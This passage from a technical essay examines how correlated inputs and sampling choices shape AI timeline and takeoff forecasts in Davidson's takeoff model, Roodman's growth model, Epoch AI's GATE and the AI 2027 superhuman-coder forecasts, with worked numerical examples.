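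Difficulty in building AGI also causes slower takeoff, even when the gap is the same. A developer can raise effective compute quickly by using a larger share of the world's existing chips. If AGI is easy to train, the largest run will still be using a small share when takeoff begins, which leaves room for this increase. In a simple calculation that assumes no help from AI, Davidson estimates that crossing a gap of two orders of magnitude takes two to three years and crossing a gap of four takes about eight. Doubling the gap more than doubles the time because using a larger share of chips covers only about one order of magnitude in both cases.

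The training requirement may depend on how much compute is available to run AI. A model can often do better if it generates many answers and picks the best, so a model with less training might match one with more if it uses more compute per task. Davidson's best guess is that the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone trained the first. Using some of that compute to let each model think longer could lower the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude, and including this trade-off makes his best-guess date about five years earlier.

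### How Davidson sampled the inputs

Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis has 10,000 runs. For most inputs he chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, where "aggressive" means a faster takeoff. Half the runs draw the input from between the conservative value and the best guess, and half from between the best guess and the aggressive value, so the best guess is the median. The draws are log-uniform within each range.

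The training requirement is the exception. Davidson took it from Cotra's distribution and shifted it up by one order of magnitude because AGI is more demanding than her transformative model. He also cut, from 10% to 4%, the probability that training needs more compute than evolution used.

Davidson correlated many of the inputs with one another, and in his summary he names three as most important. The last two columns of the table follow from the model's structure, not from separate runs.

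| Inputs | Correlation | Davidson's reason | Spread of AGI dates | Spread of takeoff lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in different areas of AI | Strong, positive | If spending on software research grows fast, spending on hardware research probably will too | Wider | Wider |
| Training requirement and gap | Medium, positive | If AGI needs a costly method such as long-horizon training, 20% of tasks probably need much less | Narrower | Wider |
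| Training requirement and growth of investment | Medium, negative | If AGI needs less compute, investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster | Wider | Wider |

The middle row has opposite effects on the two outputs because a larger gap lengthens takeoff but makes AGI arrive earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that the training requirement has a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude and the gap has a standard deviation of two. On a log scale, the requirement for 20% automation is the training requirement minus the gap. Its standard deviation is 4.5 orders of magnitude if the two are independent and 3.5 if they have a correlation of 0.5. The same correlation also makes runs with both a very high requirement and a very large gap more common, and those runs have the slowest takeoffs.

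Davidson justifies the third correlation by arguing that a low requirement leaves more room for investment to grow. The model already accounts for this when it tracks how many of the world's chips the largest run is using, so the correlation could exaggerate the effect. It is not pure double counting, because the correlation acts on growth rates, which are separate inputs.

In a note to the edition on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson says he thinks he overestimated the correlations, which makes the tails too extreme. He adds that the fixed end values have the opposite effect, since they prevent any input from taking a very surprising value. His summary gives no results with the correlations removed, so it doesn't show which error is larger. It is also less certain that the tails are too extreme for AGI dates than for takeoff, because the correlation between the requirement and the gap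 narrows the range of dates.

### Excluding impossible combinations

The inputs also become dependent because the model rules out combinations that contradict the AI capabilities of the time. If AGI needs little compute and there is a large compute gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI, the 20% system should already exist. Davidson judged that even 10²⁷ effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest training run of the time, would not be enough for such a system. The gap must therefore be less than nine orders of magnitude if AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, and less than four if it needs 10³¹.

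The simulation applies a similar test. If a set of inputs implies that AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development, the program redraws every input except the training requirement until the set passes. Cotra had already lowered the probability of training requirements close to what developers could then afford, so redrawing the requirement would count that evidence twice.

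The redrawing adds to the positive correlation Davidson had already entered between the training requirement and the gap. Unlike a copula, it also changes the distributions of individual inputs, and it lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Davidson says this shortened the median takeoff from about five years to about four. The dependence caused the change, because many of the larger gaps did not fit with the lower training requirements, although the forecaster's judgement of the gap on its own had not changed.

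The median fell further, to about three years, because Davidson allowed that AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In that case, AI could already be doing most of the research by the time it can automate 20% of tasks elsewhere.

Davidson also repeated the analysis with a training requirement centred on about 10³¹ FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower:

| Result | Median requirement (FLOP) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
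|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of full automation | 10³⁶ | 2029.6 | 2043.3 | 2100 or later |
| Year of full automation | 10³¹ | 2027 | 2033.7 | 2054.9 |
| Length of takeoff in years | 10³⁶ | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Length of takeoff in years | 10³¹ | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |

Lowering this one distribution brought the median date forward by almost ten years and shortened the median takeoff by more than a year. The two outputs are therefore best used as a pair, because early AGI with a decade-long takeoff is much less likely than it would be if they were independent.

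The takeoff figures also leave out the runs in which full automation does not arrive by 2100. In this model, runs with later automation dates tend to have slower takeoffs, so the excluded runs would probably have had some of the longest. The published 90th percentile is therefore shorter than it would be if every simulation continued until full automation. Davidson used his judgment to adjust the figures for what the model leaves out, such as delays in deployment and sudden jumps in ability. His personal median was 3 years and his 90th percentile was 20.

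### A reviewer's objections

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* contains one reviewer's detailed comments on a draft, several of which concern how the inputs interact. Davidson ranks the inputs by moving each from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement ranks first and the gap second, followed by the penalty for doing more research in parallel and the returns to software research. The reviewer objected that an input's importance may depend on the values of the others, and wanted Davidson to average over those values and to test pairs of inputs together. For example, the gap takes much longer to cross once the largest run can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips.

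The reviewer also asked for the correlation between each input and the results across all the Monte Carlo runs, with the other inputs also varying. Unlike the ranking, this correlation would reflect what one input's value implies about the others. For instance, a low training requirement is evidence of a smaller gap and faster investment, so learning that the requirement is low would shift the takeoff forecast more than the one-at-a-time test suggests.

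A separate objection is that hardware and software should not simply multiply. If they do, an algorithm that saves nine-tenths of the compute in a small training run saves nine-tenths in a large one too. The reviewer cited measurements by Droppo and Elibol of two kinds of neural network, the older LSTM and the transformer, which most current language models use. Above a crossover at about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the transformer's advantage grows with scale:

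$$\text{advantage}=\left(\frac{C}{3.5\times10^{18}}\right)^{0.18}$$

Here C is the transformer's training compute. The advantage is about tenfold at 10²⁴ FLOP and, if the pattern holds, about 1,400-fold at 10³⁶. Three more advances of this kind would make the model's estimate of algorithmic progress too low by a factor of several million. This is a long extrapolation, but it would help explain why algorithmic progress has since been so much faster than Cotra and Davidson estimated. The pattern also means that faster hardware growth makes software research more valuable, even if the simulation draws the two growth rates independently.

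The reviewer thought Davidson had probably set the gap too low as well. Some of his evidence gives only a lower bound, and averaging a lower bound of two orders of magnitude with one of five makes little sense, because the larger bound already implies the smaller. Different sources of difficulty might also add up. If the hardest language tasks need four orders of magnitude more compute than the easiest, and tasks that require learning by trial and error need another four on top, the whole gap could be eight. The reviewer also urged Davidson to switch on the trade-off between training and thinking, which was off in the draft. Davidson's published summary lists this trade-off among the reasons the model's median date is ten years earlier than Cotra's.

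### The curve below 20% automation

Another critic read the model's code and found that it calculates the requirements for 5%, 10% and 50% automation from two user inputs, the requirement for AGI and the gap. The same gap therefore sets the spacing of tasks on both sides of the 20% mark, a dependence that is easy to miss on the website.

Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³². The gap between the two grows from four to seven orders of magnitude. But the code also stretches the lower part of the curve, so the requirement for 6% automation, the point at which investment starts to grow rapidly, falls from about 10³⁰·⁷ to 10²⁹·⁷ FLOP. That growth then starts about two and a half years earlier, only because the forecaster has become more pessimistic about the hardest tasks.

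The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements below 20% stayed fixed. Takeoff in this example then lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson defended some kind of link, arguing that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably more bunched below it too. That seems reasonable as a belief about uncertain inputs, but the code makes it an exact rule, whereas a correlation would allow exceptions.

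The same critic disputed one of Davidson's general conclusions. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft report, Davidson lists lessons that he thinks apply even for readers who reject his framework. One is that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI comes sooner. This is true in the model when only the gap changes. But whatever makes takeoff slow in reality might delay AGI in other ways. For example, if practical bottlenecks make the later tasks hard to automate, they might also make it harder for AI labour to replace human labour in research.

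To show this, the critic raised the gap to seven orders of magnitude, lowered ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25 and removed the trade-off between training and thinking. Takeoff became slower and AGI came later, with the training requirement unchanged. With half the tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, the change in ρ alone reduces the maximum research speed-up from eightfold to 3.5-fold. None of the three correlations that Davidson singles out links the gap to ρ. His conclusion holds when only the gap changes, but a forecaster who learns that takeoff will be slow should consider why before inferring that AGI will be early.

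### Investment that does not respond to profit

The model doesn't include firms that decide how much to invest based on expected profits, which Davidson calls a significant weakness. Investment speeds up when AI passes the wake-up threshold, but after that its main growth rates are inputs. Investment therefore doesn't grow faster in runs where AI is unusually profitable, except through the effect on GDP, and investors don't pull back in runs where progress is disappointing.

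Davidson's program draws the investment growth rates before a run begins, so the strong correlation among them doesn't represent investors responding to results during the run. Such investors might reinforce a fast takeoff or cut off a slow one halfway through.

He was less worried about another omission, the time people need to move to new work after AI automates their old tasks. He agreed that including it would slow takeoff, but mostly in the general economy. AI might replace every truck driver, but he didn't expect it to completely take over any particular job in AI research during takeoff, and automation affects the model mainly through research.

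### The model with updated inputs

*AI Futures Model*, published in late 2025 by the group behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project, recounts that Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 at his own settings, but that compute and algorithms both improved faster than he expected. With the new data, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, consistent with the 2030 date that Crox obtained for Alexander's retrospective.

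The starting dates come from different calculations. The 2040 figure probably comes from the best-guess scenario with the trade-off between training and thinking switched on. Switching it on moves the 2044 date in the comparison with Cotra about five years earlier. The median of the Monte Carlo runs was 2043 in Davidson's report and 2045 in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which also gives a longer median takeoff of 3.6 years.

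If training compute and algorithms improve faster, effective compute reaches the level needed for 20% automation sooner, so AI starts to accelerate research earlier. A forecaster who only rescaled Cotra's curves in proportion would miss this feedback.

Davidson had anticipated part of the error. Most measurements showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming a slower doubling time of 2.5 years. He called this conservative and estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Because he took both this assumption and the training requirement from Cotra, the two forecasts were not independent checks on each other.

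## 2020 to 2025: Economic growth models and GATE

The loop in Davidson's model applies an old idea from economics to AI: an economy reinvests part of its output in whatever produces output. In June 2020, three months before Cotra posted her report, David Roodman applied the same idea to the whole of human history. He described the work for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and gave the mathematics in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). In its simplest form, his model is

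$$\frac{dY/dt}{Y}=sY^{B}$$

Y is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and the left side is its growth rate. If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate, s. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the current growth rate. With B = 0.5 and growth of 4% a year, that takes 50 years.

Roodman's full model adds depreciation and random shocks. When he fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, his preferred version gave B = 0.55 (standard error 0.05) and a median "explosion" date of 2047 (standard error 8 years). He thinks the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest, so output could rise enormously (most plausibly because of AI) or collapse, though he doesn't expect infinite output.

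### Errors from fitting parameters together

Roodman estimated all his parameters from one data series, so an error in one parameter tends to come with an error in another. For example, the model can still match the historical growth rates if the estimate of B is too high and the estimate of s is too low.

Roodman's published figures give a rough estimate of how strongly the errors in s and B are correlated. In his fit to a longer series, which starts a million years ago, s is 0.000149 and B is 0.518, with output in billions of dollars. The standard error is 19% of the estimate for s and 5% for B. Without shocks or depreciation, these values put the explosion 39 years after 2019, close to the full model's median of 2060. If the two errors were independent, shifting the result by one standard deviation in either direction would put the explosion 26 or 59 years after 2019. But Roodman's standard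 error for the date is only about 9 years. The simplified calculation produces that figure only if the errors in B and in the logarithm of s have a correlation between −0.8 and −0.9.

That correlation depends on the units of output. With output in billions of dollars, s is the growth rate of a tiny economy that produces $1 billion a year. If we measured output in multiples of its 2019 level, s would be the growth rate at that level, and its correlation with B would be about +0.8, but the forecast would be identical. A modeller who borrows a correlation from someone else's work therefore needs to define the parameters in the same way.

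For each simulated history, or rollout, Roodman draws the model's four estimated parameters together from a multivariate normal distribution, using the covariances from the fitting procedure. This is correlated sampling with correlations estimated from data, whereas Davidson had to choose his by judgement. Roodman ran 10,000 rollouts from the start of the series and another 10,000 from 2019.

Each rollout also receives random shocks, which are independent from one moment to the next, but their effects last because a shock that raises output also raises later growth. In one rollout, people might invent the wheel a thousand years early and have a larger economy from then on. Growth rates in different centuries are therefore correlated across the rollouts.

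Joint estimation covers only the errors that would arise if the model and the choice of data were right. Roodman worried that short-term fluctuations were biasing the estimate of B, so he also tried one observation per decade after 1950 instead of one per year. In the longer series, this raised B by four standard errors, from 0.52 to 0.63, and moved the median explosion date from 2060 to 2041. Random draws from the original fit would almost never produce a B that high.

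### Dependence from reinvestment

The single equation simplifies a system that Roodman describes first, with separate stocks of technology, capital, population and human capital (the skills and education of the workforce). Each stock has its own investment rate, but all investment comes from the same output. More technology raises output, which funds more capital and supports more people, and both raise output further. If one stock grows to infinity, the others either do so at the same moment or shrink as fast as depreciation allows.

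The feedback can also turn tiny differences into enormous ones. Roodman simulated two histories with the same parameters, the same starting population and no shocks. The other inputs started at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The economy with the higher value explodes around 1800, while the other never escapes poverty.

In Roodman's system, steady growth essentially requires some input to grow at a rate set outside the model. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains history similarly. For most of the past 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology could all accumulate, and growth accelerated. After the demographic transition, people had fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer meant more workers. If chips can do the work of people, more output can again mean more labour.

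### GATE

In March 2025, Epoch AI released a model built around that possibility, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), with a website where users can change the inputs. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's three modules.

The *AI development module* converts spending into effective compute, C:

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=C\,\frac{dS/dt}{S}-0.3\,C+I\,H\,S$$

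S is software efficiency, H is the computation that a dollar of chips performs in a year, and I is spending on new chips. The first term is software progress, which improves every chip already in use. The second is the 30% of the stock lost each year to failure and obsolescence. The third is new chips, the only ones that benefit from better hardware. Research spending raises H and S according to the law described earlier, but progress in each slows as it approaches a ceiling.

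Fast expansion is expensive because chip factories take years to build. At the default settings, adding chips equal to 50% of the existing stock per year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and adding 100% per year costs ten times the normal price. This limits how quickly extra investment can speed up the loop.

The *automation module* uses Davidson's idea of a gap between the compute needed for early automation and the compute needed to automate all tasks. The share of tasks that AI can do starts at 10% and rises linearly with the logarithm of effective training compute, reaching 100% at 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP by default. As in Davidson's model, extra compute per task can partly replace training. The compute available for running AI determines the number of "digital workers" on each automated task.

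The *macroeconomic module* combines human and digital workers using the same kind of production function as Davidson's model. It then combines their labour with ordinary capital to give total output.

A single imaginary decision-maker, the social planner, connects the modules. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training AI and running it. The planner aims to maximise the well-being people get from consumption over time, discounting future consumption.

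### One extra dollar

At GATE's default settings for 2025, one extra dollar of output goes through the loop as follows:

1. The planner chooses where to spend it. Suppose the choice is chips. At the normal price, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP per year.
2. If the planner uses this compute for training, it does not automate any new tasks at first. Automation beyond the initial 10% starts at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. The largest training run is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and using more compute per task can make up for at most another 2.5 orders of magnitude, which leaves a shortfall of more than two. Beyond the threshold, each further order of magnitude automates about 15% of all tasks.
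3. If the planner uses the compute to run AI, the result depends on the task. The easiest tasks need 10¹⁵ FLOP per worker per year, so the dollar's chips can do the work of a thousand people. The hardest need 10²⁴ FLOP, so the same chips would replace a millionth of a person.
4. The digital workers raise output, but the remaining human tasks limit the gain. With ordinary capital fixed, unlimited digital workers on 10% of tasks could make output at most 19% higher than if people did everything. On half of all tasks, they could roughly triple it.
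5. The extra output is available to the planner the next year, and some of it goes back into AI.

Spending the dollar on software research instead would have made every existing chip slightly more productive. The AI Futures Project groups GATE with Davidson's model as one that covers the automation of AI research. But in GATE, AI helps with research only indirectly, by making the economy richer, because the research equations take dollars as their input. And at the default settings, doubling spending on software research raises the growth rate of software efficiency by only 10%.

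### What the planner knows

Davidson set the main growth rates of AI investment before each run. In GATE, investment depends on what the planner expects, and in the basic version the planner knows exactly how much compute each level of automation will require. Changing the compute needed to automate the last few tasks can therefore change investment in the first year.

In GATE, the compute required for full automation affects investment, but the direction of the effect isn't obvious. If full automation is closer, chips are a better investment, but people will also be so rich later that they have less reason to save now. The balance depends partly on two inputs, the discount rate and the planner's aversion to unequal consumption over time. GATE therefore gives a reason for the compute requirement and investment to be linked, whereas Davidson represented that link with a negative correlation.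 The link in GATE may be too tight, however, because real investors don't know the requirement.

An optional addition to GATE makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go. The user specifies several paths that are identical up to a point, of which one leads to full automation and the others stop short. For example, suppose the planner thinks automation is equally likely to stop at 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of tasks. When AI passes 30%, the planner rules out the lowest limit and raises the probability of each remaining path from 20% to 25%. The path to full automation is always the true one, so this uncertainty affects how much the planner invests but doesn't give the user a probability distribution of dates.

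Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GATE can produce explosive growth with more than a fifth of yearly output reinvested in AI, even when the planner is unsure how much work AI can automate. GATE's default inputs put spending on chips and AI research at about $305 billion in a world economy of $110 trillion, or 0.3%. A fifth of output would be about 70 times that share. The reinvestment rate in GATE is what would be worth investing under the model's assumptions, which is different from what companies will invest, because a real company captures only some of the benefits of its research, while the planner counts them all.

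Another optional setting allows for this by making the planner underestimate the returns to research. The default factor is eight, and the same factor applies to hardware and software, so it is a shared variable. Epoch AI says making GATE's predictions realistic would require calibrating the model with real-world data and adjusting its equations and parameters.

### Single settings instead of random draws

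Erdil and colleagues don't report a Monte Carlo analysis of GATE. The model has more than thirty inputs, and the user either chooses a value for each or loads a ready-made set, such as the median, 5th percentile or 95th percentile of every input. For each set of values, the program searches for the planner's best plan and displays one future. Users can compare several futures side by side, but GATE doesn't estimate how likely each is.

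A scenario that sets every input to its 5th percentile can be much less likely than 5%. Suppose the result is the sum of four equally important, normally distributed inputs. If the inputs are independent, the chance of a result at least as low as the scenario's is about 1 in 2,000. If each pair has a correlation of 0.7, the chance is about 3%, and it reaches 5% only if all four always rise and fall together. Without knowing how the inputs depend on each other, a user can't tell whether the ready-made "low" scenario is a serious possibility or extremely unlikely.

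GATE's best-known date for AGI is 2034, which the AI Futures Project reports as the model's prediction with median parameters. This date comes from one run with every input at its median, so it may differ from the median of many runs, as happened with the two independent delays in the earlier example.

If the median settings match the published defaults, the 2034 date requires the largest training run's effective compute to grow about seven- or eightfold a year. That is slower than the 10.7-fold growth that Crox found for 2020 to 2025 and the following few years. The 2034 date isn't independent evidence for the compute requirement, because Erdil and colleagues took their central estimate of that requirement from Cotra's report. The AI Futures Project considers comparisons with the brain weaker evidence for the requirement than trends in AI benchmark performance.

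### Inputs that users should change together

GATE's website lets users change each input separately, but Erdil and colleagues calculated several of them from others. For example, the growth rate of software efficiency at the start of a run is

$$g_S=\theta\,S^{-\varphi}\,(\text{research spending})^{\lambda}$$

This is the earlier law with φ in place of β and an added scaling factor, θ. Erdil and colleagues chose θ so that software efficiency grows at 70% a year when λ = 0.14 and spending is $5 billion. If a user raises λ to 0.25, within the permitted range, and leaves θ unchanged, the initial growth rate jumps to more than 800% a year. The user may have meant only that research responds more strongly to spending, but the model would no longer match the 70% growth rate used to calibrate it.

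Roodman's s and B raise the same problem, but his method estimates the parameters and their covariances together. GATE's inputs come from many separate studies, so there is no common covariance to draw from. Erdil and colleagues also derived φ from λ and an estimate of r, so anyone who changes λ should reconsider φ too.

GATE links the compute requirement to the gap in a similar way. By default, the gap is 55% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run in 2025 and the requirement for full automation. The gap is 4 orders of magnitude with a requirement of 10³³ FLOP, and 8.4 with 10⁴¹. This rule always puts the start of further automation above the largest existing run, so GATE avoids the impossible combinations that Davidson had to redraw. It also makes the gap depend exactly on the requirement, although the evidence for that relationship is weak. A user who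 expects a very large compute requirement but a narrow gap must change both inputs.

### Why feedback doesn't replace correlation

The feedback in GATE makes it unnecessary to add a correlation between types of investment. The planner already responds to the prospects for AI when dividing output between chips, hardware research and software research, so adding Davidson's correlation between them would be double counting.

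Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research, or how much faster research goes with more researchers, using data from Stockfish, a chess program. This was the best data they had, and it suggested an exponent of 0.4. They multiplied that by 0.35 to convert from researchers to dollars, and used the result, λ = 0.14, for both hardware and software. If chess programming is a poor guide to AI research, or if the conversion is wrong, both exponents will probably be wrong in the same direction. These errors are linked only because the modellers used the same evidence for both exponents, not because of anything in the simulated economy.

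To see how much this might matter, suppose research spending rises a hundredfold and each exponent is equally likely to be half or double the estimate. Suppose also that θ is adjusted to keep today's growth rates and that research does not get harder. Hardware and software efficiency together then grow at about 135% a year if both exponents are low, about 350% if both are high, and between 195% and 295% if one is low and the other high. Each extreme has a one-in-four chance if the errors are independent, but a one-in-two chance if both exponents share the same error, since the intermediate results are then impossible.

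GATE's feedback would then increase the difference, because faster progress makes the economy larger, which funds more research. This loop operates in every run, but it doesn't affect how often the two exponents are both too high. A modeller who wanted a distribution of dates from GATE would still have to set that frequency separately.

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the compute requirement, the cost of expanding chip production and the returns to research are highly uncertain, and that varying these inputs can't fully address problems with the model's structure. GATE omits productivity growth outside AI, which may make its economic forecasts too conservative, and the supply of training data, which may make its automation dates too early. The direction of the error is unclear for other simplifications. GATE assumes a planner who coordinates everything and who may invest faster or slower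 than competing companies would. It also uses a single measure of effective compute, which combines making existing abilities more efficient with creating new ones.

They also cite research by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. This could matter for GATE's central forecast, because full automation needs a training run within that range, about 10³⁰ actual FLOP, even with software at its default ceiling and the maximum help from extra compute per task.

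An omitted factor can also create a dependence between the inputs that remain. If good training data is scarce, AI may need more compute to learn the hardest tasks, and software research may yield less. GATE has no input for data, so a user exploring this possibility has to raise the compute requirement and lower the returns to software research together.

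## April 2025: How the AI 2027 forecasts linked their inputs

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research, along with several numerical forecasts. The forecasters estimated how many months each missing ability would take to develop, mostly by judgement, whereas Davidson's model and GATE calculate progress from spending and compute.

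Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder* (SC). A company has an SC when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The original forecast, which Lifland revised the following month, used two methods. A companion forecast covers the takeoff after SC.

### Extending the trend in time horizons

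The simpler method starts from a measurement by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI system has an 80% *time horizon* of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found that time horizons had been doubling every few months, so the forecasters estimated the time horizon required for SC and counted the doublings needed to reach it.

If each doubling takes D months and SC needs n of them, steady growth takes nD months. In the accelerating version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which gives

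$$T=D\,\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}$$

There is also a slowing version, in which each doubling takes 10% longer. The inputs are as follows, with 80% intervals in brackets:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed for SC | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
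| Chance of steady, accelerating or slowing growth | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Companies' lead over their public releases | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

The horizons are in working time, so a one-year horizon is 2,000 hours. The simulation subtracts the last input, because a company will have SC before the public does. It also allows for AI speeding up research, as the second method does.

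Lifland and Jurkovic describe no correlation among these inputs, and they don't say whether their program includes one. But the inputs interact even if the program draws them independently. Going from a 15-minute horizon to a 10-year horizon takes about 16 doublings, which last 73 months if growth is steady and 37 months if it accelerates. Going to 1,200 years takes about 23 doublings, which last 104 and 41 months. Raising the required horizon 120-fold therefore adds two and a half years under steady growth and four months under accelerating growth.

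Lifland also seems to have believed that the required horizon and the growth shape were related. He wanted an even longer upper tail for the required horizon but didn't think it mattered much, because he expected growth to accelerate once horizons reached years. That expectation is a reason to make acceleration more likely in runs that need very long horizons. The April model instead fixed the probability of acceleration at the start of each run, so more than half of the 1,200-year runs had no acceleration, and these produced some of the latest dates.

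The doubling time and the growth shape also rest partly on the same evidence. METR had measured a doubling time of 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but 3.5 months since 2024. The forecasters used the recent speed-up both to shorten their estimate of the doubling time and to support the possibility of acceleration. If the speed-up was temporary, both inputs are too optimistic.

For example, suppose the doubling time is either 3.5 or 7 months, growth is either accelerating or steady, and SC needs a 10-year horizon. The two optimistic values together give 29 months, the two pessimistic ones give 114, and both mixed combinations give 57. If the inputs are independent and each value is equally likely, half the runs give 57 months, but if the same mistake affects both inputs, none do.

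The required horizon also contains an implicit assumption about dependence. Lifland thought a horizon of 6 months on real work at an AI company would be enough (80% interval one week to 12 years). He raised this to 10 years for METR's tasks because they leave out difficulties of real work, such as the lack of clear feedback. A single number therefore covers every ability that the tasks do not measure. The forecaster does not have to decide how the difficulties of those abilities are related, but readers cannot see what has been assumed.

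### Adding up the gaps

Lifland gave much more weight to the second method, *benchmarks and gaps*, which estimates the missing abilities separately. It starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research-engineering tasks such as writing training scripts and making code run faster. The forecasters used five of its seven tasks and counted the benchmark as saturated at an average score of 1.5, roughly the score they thought the best human could reach with eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6.

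The AI 2027 forecasters fitted a curve to past benchmark scores and projected saturation in 2026. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, who read the code, says the program doesn't use that curve. Each forecaster instead entered a range of dates. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

Seven gaps then separate saturation from SC. The table gives their median sizes in months, with Lifland's 80% intervals. The last column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

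| Gap: what the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: tasks that take people about a month | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity: work in very large codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback: work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects: handle several connected codebases | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 | 2 |
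| Specialisation: do the exact work of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed: run 30 times as many agents, 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland and Jurkovic calculated the first gap from the horizon at saturation, the horizon required and the doubling time. The other six gaps are inputs with lognormal distributions. The gaps are measured in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace, so the number of calendar months depends on how fast research is going.

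Each milestone requires everything in the previous one plus one more ability. An AI can't reach a later milestone first, so the simulation adds the gaps together. If companies could work on all the abilities at the same time, the time to SC would depend only on the longest gap, and the six lognormal gaps would matter much less. But the gap estimates already assume the sequence. For example, Lifland made the gap for parallel projects small because he thought an AI that had crossed the earlier gaps would have most of the necessary skills.

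### The correlation of 0.7

The program draws the gaps with the Gaussian copula described earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic explain why they made the correlation positive but not why they chose 0.7, and they report no results for any other value.

The forecasters' disagreements give some support to a positive correlation. On all six lognormal gaps, the FutureSearch median is higher than Lifland's, and Jurkovic's is never higher than Lifland's. The medians add up to 62 months for FutureSearch, 24.5 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. If each FutureSearch median had independently been equally likely to fall above or below Lifland's, all six differences would have had the same sign only once in 32 times. This is weak evidence, because Jurkovic borrowed some of Lifland's reasoning and because a generally cautious forecaster might give high numbers for everything. Even so, a forecaster's mistake could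 raise all six estimates in the same way as general caution.

Some of the forecasters' reasons suggest a negative correlation between gaps instead. Lifland assumed that an AI able to handle massive coding projects would already have closed 50% to 90% of the feedback gap, since such projects involve plenty of poor feedback. An AI that had to learn more at the earlier stage may therefore have less left to learn at the later one.

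The FutureSearch forecasters had a similar concern about planning. They expected AI to need strong planning skills to pass the early milestones, and thought those skills would then help it work without feedback. If AI passed the early milestones without them, planning could become the main bottleneck later. They gave this reason for both the feedback gap and the last gap, which implies that those two should rise and fall together, but that either could be large because the earlier gaps were small. A single coefficient for every pair of gaps can't represent both relationships.

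### What the correlation does to the total

Lifland and Jurkovic report only one correlation, so the calculation below illustrates the effect of other correlations, using Lifland's published medians and intervals. It is not one of their results. It adds the six lognormal gaps and leaves out the time-horizon gap and all changes in the pace of research. The medians in the first two rows and the chances in the last column are approximate.

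| Correlation | Mean (months) | Standard deviation (months) | Median (months) | Chance of less than 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 100 | 44 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 68 | 146 | 30 | 22% |
| 1 | 68 | 185 | 24.5 | 30% |

As expected, correlation leaves the mean unchanged and increases the standard deviation. But the increase is a poor guide to how the dates change, because it comes mainly from a few extremely long runs getting even longer. Whether such a run lasts 40 years or 80 makes little difference to a forecast of the next decade. The chance that the six gaps take more than ten years is about one in eight in all three rows.

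The early dates change far more. A total of less than a year requires all six gaps to be fairly small, which almost never happens if they are independent. With a correlation of 0.7, if one gap is small, the others tend to be small too, and the chance of a total under a year rises about sevenfold. The median falls by more than a year.

So the correlation makes the forecast more aggressive as well as less certain. This may surprise readers who expect correlation only to add uncertainty, and it matters for a scenario in which SC arrives just two years after publication.

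At a correlation of 1, the median of the total equals the sum of the six medians. titotal uses that sum, 24.5 months, to describe a typical run of the model, but warns that the median of a sum of lognormal inputs is higher than the sum of their medians. For these six gaps, the difference is about 5 months at a correlation of 0.7 and about 20 months if the gaps are independent.

### Faster progress and a slowdown in 2029

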